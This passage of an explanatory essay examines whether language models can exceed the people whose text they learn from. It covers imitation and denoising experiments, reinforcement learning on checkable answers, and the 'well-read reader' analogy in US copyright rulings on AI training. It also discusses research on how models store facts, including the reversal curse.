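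Voting fails when players make the same mistake. If 60% of them fall into a trap, the imitator falls into it 60% of the time at τ = 1 and every time near τ = 0. Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its games lacked variety, since the players agreed more often about what to do in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. The player rated 2000 knows things that players rated 1500 don't, and a vote among the weaker players can't supply that knowledge.

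The improvement was also modest in absolute terms. Even at the lowest temperature, the model capped at 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Choosing between experts and combining what they know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources, one of which is cancelling out their errors. To test the three separately, they invented a world of fictional people and places, then simulated experts who wrote about it, each holding some true beliefs and some false ones. They then trained language models on the experts' writing.

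| How the model surpasses each expert | What the training text needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: errors cancel out | experts who make different mistakes | over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right |
| Selection: the model follows whoever knows the subject | experts who write more about what they know | near-perfect accuracy from enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts |
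| Generalisation: the model combines facts that no one expert has | many examples of combined facts | 34% accuracy on new combinations, against 20% for a simple shortcut |

Selection works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. For two experts a and b, let r be the quality of an expert's answer to a question, and g the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. A model that reproduces the mixture of their answers can beat both only if

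average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Lawyers write more about contract law than other people do, and they get it right more often, so the product is positive. The product can be negative for a popular myth if the people who believe the myth write about it more than those who know it is false.

Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town. A model trained on both should be able to name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace. After training on 80,000 combined facts of this type, each within a single expert's knowledge, the model got 34% of the combinations across experts right. When it could write down the intermediate fact, it got over 60%. The researchers point out that this turns the task into selection, because the model can then look up two facts that were each known to some expert.

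Preliminary tests by Abreu and colleagues suggested that larger models were not much better at combining facts without writing down the middle step. More varied wording of the individual facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%. Both results suggest that the content of the training text matters more than network size for this ability.

These experiments refute C2 if it means that a model can't beat the best individual it learned from, but not if it means that a model can't beat all of those people working together. If the experts had met, they could have voted, chosen the right expert and combined two people's facts themselves. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would learn to do something that isn't in its sources.

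### Training on answers that a program can check

The ceiling argument is about prediction, but AI companies no longer rely on prediction alone. As The New Atlantis explains, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback on ChatGPT before releasing it in 2022. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and OpenAI trained the language model to score well with that network. This process doesn't always make a model more capable. GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam before it and 77% after, although its results across a wide range of tests stayed about the same. The process also depends on human judgment, since people can reward only what they recognise as good.

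For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a human. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies such verifiable rewards as one reason for the rise of reasoning models like o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The program scores each of the model's attempts 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For code, it runs a set of tests. Training then compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem.

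If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone would have written the solution. Training of this kind also let programs surpass people at Go, where the winner of a game is easy to check. Astral Codex Ten mentions a common objection that such training only adds layers on top of a next-token predictor. The finished model still gives a probability to every possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, these probabilities are no longer forecasts of what a human writer would put next, so C1 doesn't describe the model accurately.

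### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

This kind of training could still be limited by what the model learned from people, if it only makes good answers that the model already gave occasionally more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance q of solving a problem on each attempt, then

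pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The following invented example shows how training could raise a model's score on one attempt and lower it on many:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
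| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

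Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that the original model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reasoned correctly. In programming, passing a whole set of tests by chance is nearly impossible.

By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model (distillation) extended the range of problems it could solve, so a model can evidently learn new methods from better text.

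Later papers suggest that the narrowing is a fault in the method rather than a limit on reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the original model rarely solves. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one less than 8% of the time. Training therefore seldom reinforces the correct solution, and updates for other problems can erase it because they change the same parameters. In a test with 3,000 problems, a method that kept the model close to its original probabilities on such problems preserved the rare solutions.

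*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can take a model beyond its original abilities, not just preserve old solutions, if the problems come in a suitable order. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no training signal from it, but practice on easier problems may raise its chances until some attempts succeed. Yue and colleagues had not ruled this out, since they criticised only current methods and called for longer training and better exploration.

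Pass@k is also a poor guide to long tasks, where small error rates add up. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 1,024. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The ability would look new on this test, although the original model could already do each step most of the time. Whether to call it new is partly a matter of definition. Yue and colleagues point out that, with a large enough k, even a program that typed random tokens would solve every problem.

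Reinforcement learning gets rid of occasional errors, as low temperature did for the chess models, but a checker can also correct common ones. If 60% of a model's attempts make the same mistake, voting gives the wrong answer, while the checker rewards the other 40%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model better than most of the people who wrote its training text, though only on tasks where a program can recognise success.

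### How much recent progress is due to scale

These later stages of training make it harder to use recent models as evidence about scale. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less total computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Epoch explained that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training instead of a larger pretraining run. GPT-5 was still clearly better at mathematics and programming. If the estimate is right, more computation can't explain that improvement, and more training on predicting text probably doesn't either, though better-chosen training text may have contributed.

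Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 0.1% of groups do. Pretraining on more text can therefore make later training much more productive, so it makes little sense to credit each stage with a fixed share of the result.

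Argument A is about text and parameters, so the cleanest evidence on it comes from comparing models of different sizes before any reinforcement learning, as Kaplan and colleagues and Du and colleagues did.

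## The reader of a billion books

Argument B compares a model to a well-read person. Taken literally, this would be an otherwise ordinary person who never dies, reads a billion books at a normal speed and forgets little of them. People who compare models to such a reader draw very different conclusions. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court disagreed about whether the comparison helps excuse AI companies that copy books without permission.

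### How long a billion books would take

In a 2019 review of studies of reading speed, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a book of 90,000 words takes 6.3 hours. If the reader puts in eight hours every day, she finishes about 460 books a year and needs

1,000,000,000 × 6.3 hours ÷ (8 × 365 hours a year) ≈ 2.2 million years

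Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have been writing for about 5,000. A person who reads a book a week for 70 years, which takes 54 minutes a day, finishes about 3,600 books. A TidBITS writer who compares his own reading to training a model says he has read perhaps several thousand books and more than 100,000 articles. He is sure he forgets nearly everything he reads.

The table gives the training text of two current models as a number of books of the same length. The last column uses the corrected scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to estimate how much of a model's loss above the unavoidable minimum would come from its limited training text.

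| | Books | Tokens | Reading time at eight hours a day | Extra loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A book a week for 70 years | 3,600 | 0.4 billion | 8 years | 1.43 |
| Kimi K2 | 129 million | 15.5 trillion | 280,000 years | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 275 million | 33 trillion | 590,000 years | 0.024 |
| The undying reader | 1 billion | 120 trillion | 2.2 million years | 0.015 |

These loss estimates are rough, because the formula comes from much smaller models and assumes that all the extra text is new and of the same kind. Even so, they show that the same number of books affects a person and a model very differently. A model trained only on 3,600 books, enough to make a person well read, would predict text badly. Going from Kimi K2's training text to a billion books would lower the loss by only about 0.016, roughly half the estimated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

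There are also far fewer than a billion books. In 2010, Google counted 129,864,880 in the world, treating different editions as different books. The undying reader would therefore run out about an eighth of the way through her task and have to move on to web pages, forum posts and computer code.

Kimi K2's training text is almost exactly as long as all the books in Google's count would be at 90,000 words each, but most training text doesn't come from books. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a copyright ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and two collections of books.

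One of those collections was Books3, a set of pirated books. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, put its size at 196,640 books in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). That is about 24 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the tokens used to train Kimi K2. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in all, which would come to about 5% of Kimi K2's training tokens.

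Many of those copies were duplicates. The court listed 22 copies of six books by the authors who sued. If every book had been duplicated at that rate, seven million copies would contain fewer than two million different books, though popular titles were probably duplicated more than most. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but they also add text that no person wrote, such as the machine-reworded passages in Kimi K2's data.

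The undying reader's memory also differs from a model's. By the earlier storage estimate, Kimi K2 could hold at most about an eighth of its training text.

### Only well read, or no longer like a person

People use the comparison to support three different claims:

- The deflating use: a language model is only well read, so its abilities are less impressive than they look.
- The inflating use: anything that had read so much would no longer be like a person.
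- The permissive use: learning from books is what readers do, so AI companies may train models on them.

The deflating and inflating uses both appear in *When we calculate how many well-constructed sentences remain for AI to ingest* (Althouse, 2023), a blog post that quotes an Atlantic article by the journalist Ross Andersen. Andersen estimated that ten trillion words, slightly less than Kimi K2's 11.6 trillion, would cover all digitised books and scientific papers and much of the world's blogging. He compared ChatGPT with his 13-year-old son, who he thought understood text much more subtly despite having taken in far fewer words. A commenter, JK Brown, wrote that speed-reading gives people game-show knowledge, while real learning takes thinking and brooding.

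These remarks are from January 2023, and models have improved greatly since. Using the comparison to play down models also has a problem that doesn't depend on the date. To be well read, a person has to understand what she reads. Someone who looked at every page of a library in a language she didn't know would not be well read. Anyone who calls a model "only well read" therefore grants it the understanding that sceptics usually want to deny.

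The psychologist Alison Gopnik avoids this problem by comparing language models to ways of passing on knowledge, such as libraries and print, rather than to readers. This is a more consistent way to play down their abilities. But a library contains only the answers that someone has written down, while some small networks can add numbers longer than any they trained on.

Andersen and Althouse also disagreed about what a machine that had read everything would be like. Andersen wrote that if AI ever surpasses human thought, we can console ourselves that it is made in our image and knows our oldest stories. Althouse, a retired law professor, replied, "Those things are alien," and thought that their knowledge of our stories should make us wary. She doubted that speed-reading more text would improve her own mind, and said she couldn't do it anyway because, as a human, she would get tired, balky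 and peevish.

Her reply shows why the thought experiment is hard to interpret. A reader who could keep going for 2.2 million years would be unlike us before she opened a book. She would also have 16 hours a day for other things, and that experience might change her more than the reading did, so if she seemed alien, we couldn't tell whether the books were the reason.

Premise B1, that people who read more know more and can do more, doesn't help here, because our evidence for it comes from people who have read at most several thousand books. The undying reader has read about 275,000 times as many as the person who reads one a week. We can only guess whether she would be the same kind of person with more facts or something else.

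### Hinton on copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has a more specific reason for thinking digital minds are unlike ours. When he left Google in 2023, he told the BBC that many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share their knowledge instantly. He compared this to a group of 10,000 people in which everyone automatically knows whatever any one of them learns.

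Developers train large models by running many copies at once. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and computes its own gradients. The program then averages the gradients and makes the same change to the parameters of every copy, so each copy also learns from the text that the others processed.

A million people reading eight hours a day could read as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on in about 100 days. But each of them would have read only 129 books, and they could share what they learned only by talking and writing. A 20-token sentence carries about 40 bits of information at Kimi K2's loss, whereas a complete copy of the model's parameters is 2.1 terabytes, or about 17 trillion bits.

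Hinton also argues that digital minds need not die. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he contrasts ordinary computing, in which the same parameters work on any suitable machine, with "mortal computation", in which knowledge works only on one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Brains are mortal in this sense, since one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Books let some human knowledge outlive its owner, but each new reader has to learn it from the beginning, whereas a copy of a model starts with everything the original had learned.

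This is the best argument for the inflating use, but it has limits. Models can average their gradients only if they have the same design and parameters, so Kimi K2 and Claude can't pool their learning this way. Copies of a released chatbot don't learn from one another's conversations either, unless the company trains them further on those conversations. The argument also has little to do with the amount of reading, since copies of a model trained on 3,600 books could share their learning just as easily and would be just as hard to destroy.

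### How both sides used the comparison in court

The permissive use matters in law because training requires copying. In the United States, a copyright owner can generally forbid others to copy a book unless the copying is fair use. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which have a new purpose or character.

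AI companies have compared training to human learning to argue that training is fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (May 2025) quotes Meta's statement that the process behind generative AI "is similar to human learning". It also cites *Fair Learning* (2021), in which the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue that people, like machines, often copy an author's words when they want only the ideas. *Copyright AI Training and Innovation*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, likens training to reading many books to understand grammar, plot structure or artistic styles.

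Opponents of the companies have made the same comparison. The three authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* argued that using their books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. In *Kadrey*, law professors who supported 13 authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading it. The professors said Meta's use was not transformative because it had used the books for the purpose they were written for.

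### Alsup and Chhabria

In *Bartz*, on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison and used it against the authors. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. He thought people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

He then imagined someone who reads all the modern classics for their exceptional writing, memorises them and writes in a blend of their styles. He said copyright law would not forbid this. This person is a small-scale version of the undying reader, with the same good memory. When the authors objected that AI would produce an explosion of competing books, Alsup answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

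Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan millions of printed books it had bought, because it destroyed the originals and kept only one digital copy of each. But he refused to excuse the library of pirated books. Even if training is like reading, a company still has to get its books lawfully. Alsup wrote that, unlike someone who buys a textbook and keeps it, someone who copies it from a pirate site has already broken the law.

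In *Making Sense of the First Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings*, the law firm Manatt criticises Alsup's comparison of the models with a reader who hopes to become a writer. Manatt says the comparison "anthropomorphizes and normalizes machine learning" and that other courts might reject it.

Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren as "this inapt analogy". He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the harm from this competition market dilution. He thought readers would still buy Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but that AI-written books could take sales from lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson. Similarly, he thought AI books might not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha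 Christie from getting noticed.

The undying reader would do publishers very little harm. If she gave up reading and typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, she could write about 78 books of 90,000 words each in a year. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish one in 20 minutes, so 1,000 copies running day and night could write 26 million a year. Chhabria was worried about how fast a model writes and how many people can use it at once, and neither depends on whether it reads as we do.

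Rejecting the comparison also helped Meta. Chhabria disagreed with the law professors and held that a model's "consumption of a book is different than a person's", because the model extracts statistical patterns by predicting words billions or trillions of times. He added that Meta had made a tool for anyone to use, while a professor who copies a book for a student teaches only one person. Both differences supported his finding that Meta's use was highly transformative, but the tool's wide availability counted against Meta when he considered the market for books.

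Meta won the case because the 13 authors had presented almost no evidence of market dilution. Chhabria stressed that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and he expected authors with better evidence to win many similar cases. The Authors Guild welcomed his rejection of what it called a "flawed comparison".

The two judges agreed more than their language suggests. Both found the training highly transformative, and both refused to count the fees authors might have earned by licensing books for it. They disagreed mainly about whether a flood of new, non-infringing books is a harm that copyright law should prevent.

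### Perfect copies and imperfect memories

The U.S. Copyright Office had rejected the use of this comparison to justify training six weeks before the rulings. It said that training a model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but not because training resembles human learning. Fair use doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. A student can't copy every book in the library to educate herself, and has to buy or borrow them instead.

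The Office also thought that people and models learn differently. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their personalities and memories, whereas training involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis. The resulting model can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

The point about copies compares a person's memory with the files that a company collects for training. Those files are perfect copies, but so is the book on a person's shelf. A person's memory corresponds to what the model keeps in its parameters, which is also incomplete, although a model may be able to reproduce some passages word for word. Training does differ from ordinary reading in the number of copies it requires. Anthropic copied each book so many times during training that it said even estimating the number would be impractical. This difference is important for copyright law,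 but it doesn't show whether the model understands the books.

The report's legal status is uncertain. The Office issued it as a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025, less than 24 hours before the government dismissed the head of the Office (Manatt, *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*). There was still no final version in July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025).

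### The first appeal decision

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters had sued Ross Intelligence over headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the Westlaw database. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, Ross hired a company to turn headnotes into about 25,000 training memos. Ross used the memos to train a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions.

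The court ruled against Ross. It found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross's search engine did much the same job as Westlaw and was meant to replace it. Ross could have worked from the free court opinions. Copying the headnotes was easier, but the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying", as the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports.

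The Third Circuit also counted damage to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data, the kind of loss that Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count for books. Authors Alliance called the decision "a Disservice to Fair Use" in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

Ross's system didn't write anything new, and the court distinguished it from models that do. The decision therefore leaves open whether training a chatbot on books is fair use, and gives little guidance on comparing a chatbot to a reader.

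### What the judges assumed about the models

None of these rulings is good evidence about how language models work. Alsup assumed the authors were right that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. He could assume this because Anthropic filtered what users received, and the authors didn't allege that any copied text had reached the public. In *Kadrey*, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Both judges found the training transformative, though they started from very different accounts of what a model stores.

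Their technical descriptions are also unreliable. Alsup wrote that before training, Anthropic reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". Chatbot developers don't normally do this, since a model must be able to write "studying". Chhabria described training as removing a word from a text and predicting what it was, which is not the same as predicting the next token. The parties in Chhabria's case didn't dispute the basic facts about language models, so he had no reason to examine them closely.

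More accurate descriptions probably wouldn't have changed either result. An appeals court had already found Google's scanning of millions of books highly transformative, though Google used the scans to build a search index, which doesn't read as a person does. Even if a model read exactly as a person does, it could still write millions of books a year, so Chhabria's objection would stand.

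## How a model takes in text and how a person reads

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether training resembles reading, but neither had to work out how a model takes in a sentence. Premise B2 of the well-read comparison, that a language model learns by reading, depends on that process. One way to test the premise is to compare how a model and a person take in the same sentence, "Dante was born in Florence".

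### One sentence, two learners

During pretraining, the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" arrives as part of a web page, in a batch that may contain millions of other tokens. The model predicts each token on the page from the tokens before it, all in one pass. Suppose it gives "Florence" a probability of 2% after "Dante was born in". The update for the whole batch changes the parameters slightly, so "Florence" might get 2.1% next time, and training moves on to the next batch.

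Suppose a woman reads the same sentence on a train. She chose the biography because she had enjoyed the *Inferno*. She knows English and knows what cities are, so she learns only which city it was. She may recall that Dante's tomb is in Ravenna, wonder why, and guess that the author mentions Florence because the city will exile him. A month later, she may remember both the fact and being on the train when she read it.

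Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A model halfway through pretraining also has a good command of English from earlier batches. Guessing that an exile is coming would help it predict the next chapter, so training can reward that kind of inference too. People read more slowly at words to which a language model assigns a low probability, and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, use this link to test how human-like small models are. A model does the same amount of calculation for each token of these words as for any other token, but in training they usually change its parameters more.

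Models and people differ more clearly in who chooses the text. A reader who doesn't understand why Dante left Florence can look it up, whereas developers decide what a model gets next, usually by shuffling the training text.

Riley Goodside, an engineer known for his experiments with prompts, objected to using the word "read" for language models. In a remark quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), he said that a model knows all of Shakespeare's works but can't say which it read first, so in a material sense it hasn't read them. He added, "To read is to think," and said that a model has room for inspiration only when someone is using it.

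The point about order is partly empirical, and Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found evidence against a strong version of it. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on six sets of questions about people, one set after another, replacing the real names with made-up ones. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activity to tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. With some extra training, the model itself could name the set a person came from about 80% of the time. After thirty more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still about 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

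So training can leave a trace of when a model learned something. But when the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the "most recent" end, so the trace seems to follow the latest encounter more than the first. *Hamlet* probably occurs many times in a large collection of web text, in full and in quotations, so a model may have no single first encounter with it.

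People often can't remember reading a text either, but they have still read it. The TidBITS writer who compared his reading to training says he might not recognise an article he read a year ago. Goodside's remark about thinking is the stronger objection. The woman on the train stopped to ask a question and answered it before she read on. In ordinary pretraining, the model generates no text between one sentence and the next, and any inference it makes has to fit into a single pass through its layers.

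### A child's hundred million words

By early adolescence, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words, or about 21,000 a day. Kimi K2's training text is about 116,000 times as long. This difference is the most common reason people give for saying that models and people must learn in different ways.

The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because Kimi K2 can do far more than a 13-year-old in law, chemistry or Portuguese. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. In 2025, the organisers' collection for the main track included 29 million words of speech addressed to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and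 15 million from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia. Models could go through their text at most ten times, because children don't hear everything dozens of times.

The results depend heavily on the skill being tested. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some of the 2025 models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The amount of language a child encounters seems to be nearly enough for a model to learn this kind of grammar.

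On GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, the small models scored lower than both Llama and people. On a test of basic world knowledge with two options per question, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of conversational judgment, such as noticing when a reply is irrelevant, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

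No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the winning design from 2024. That design learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a passage, and it scored higher than a standard next-token model trained on the same text. The most popular idea was again to arrange the text from easy to hard, as a school would, but changes to the network or its training task worked better. Other entrants had a larger model respond to the small one's writing, as a parent might. Charpentier and colleagues say this isn't yet as effective as plain training on natural text.

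Better material doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between how children and models learn. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for the 2026 BabyLM challenge that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

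### What evolution and the senses add

The usual reply is that the word count leaves out most of what a child learns from. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain, and the senses take in a great deal that nobody puts into words. On this view, a model needs trillions of words because it starts from random numbers and learns only from text.

The part about evolution is plausible, but evolution can't have supplied anything like the missing text. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each can carry 2 bits, so it would fit in 0.8 gigabytes. Kimi K2's parameters take up about 2,700 times as much space. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system. Writing is a recent invention, and a baby can learn whichever language the people around it speak. Evolution must therefore have supplied mainly a good way of learning,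 and its closest counterparts in a model are the network's design and the rule that updates its parameters.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model is trained on a realistic amount of text for a child, its built-in biases (its design, starting values and update rule) dominate. BabyLM fits this account, because changes to design and training task made the most difference. Such a model's success therefore doesn't show that a child learns in the same way, unless independent evidence shows that the child has similar biases.

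Little of the gap remains in grammar, but a lot remains in world knowledge and conversation, and a child's experience of objects and people probably accounts for part of it. But according to the reply, the gap exists because people have better ways of learning and more to learn from, so anyone who accepts the reply has to admit that a model doesn't learn as a reader does.

It also applies mainly to childhood. When the woman on the train reads where Dante was born, she sees and hears nothing about Florence beyond what is in the sentence. Like her, a model late in pretraining already has plenty of background knowledge. The two are therefore easier to compare by how they pick up one new fact than by how many words they have read.

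### How many times a model needs to meet a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's knowledge depends on repetition. They searched the training text of several models for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The counts overstate how many documents were useful, because only a third of those the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

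Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts just because the questions about them are harder. They deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves probably made the difference. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which is further evidence that those questions aren't harder. But the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this result isn't evidence about human memory.

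Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models knew more rare facts. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as Kimi K2, to do well on them. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which are now old. But in *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 was still less accurate about obscure people and things than about famous ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, concludes that larger scale has raised average performance but that failures on rarely mentioned facts persist.

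People may also forget a fact they have read only once, so models aren't alone in needing repetition. It is stranger that a model can store a sentence word for word and still be unable to use it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained networks from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people to teach them the question format. They then tested the networks on the same questions about the other half.

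When each person had only one biography, always with the sentences in the same order, the networks learned to reproduce it but got almost none of the test questions right. Neither longer training nor a larger network helped, although the largest one tested had only 682 million parameters. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different wording, or when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

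The researchers then checked at which words in the text a network's internal activity contained each fact. When the network had trained on varied biographies of each person, they could read off a person's birthday or university from the activity at the person's name. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the information was spread across the words that came before the fact in the text. The network had learned that a certain run of words leads to "Menlo Park", but had not linked Menlo Park to Anya Forger. If the woman on the train remembers the sentence about Dante at all, she can answer a question about it in words that the book never used.

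Two further results make the contrast less stark. Training on varied biographies of some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also improved the answers about people with only one biography. And a network that received the biographies and the questions together from the start answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly. But it learned first from the questions and answers and only later used the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test, and note that people usually read the textbook first.

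This work used small networks and artificial text, but Allen-Zhu and Li report that a later study confirmed the effect in a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They advise rewording important material before pretraining, which also worked for Kimi K2's developers. Facts about famous people already appear on the web in many different wordings.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported a related failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 and Llama models further on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete sentences that began with Hawthorne's name. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random name.

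The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. When asked questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", it could name the parent 79% of the time. Given the parent, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. This test is weaker evidence than the one with invented facts, because far more pages are about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and many people would have the same difficulty. The invented facts avoid that problem because they appeared only in training data that the researchers controlled.

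The training task suggests an explanation. Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" makes the title more probable after the name. It doesn't train the model to produce the name after the title, because the name came first. More parameters don't change this, and *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) notes that the effect has appeared in models of every size.

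*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that failure on a reversed question counts only if the original fact supports an answer. "Who was born in Florence?" would be a bad test, since Dante is one of many correct answers.

Other training tasks reduce the problem. A model trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence sometimes has to recover the name from the title. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared such methods on four tests of reversal. The methods worked only if training had made the model predict the first of the two names in a sentence as well as the second. The researchers found that, inside the networks, the two directions looked more like separate entries than like one fact that could be used both ways.

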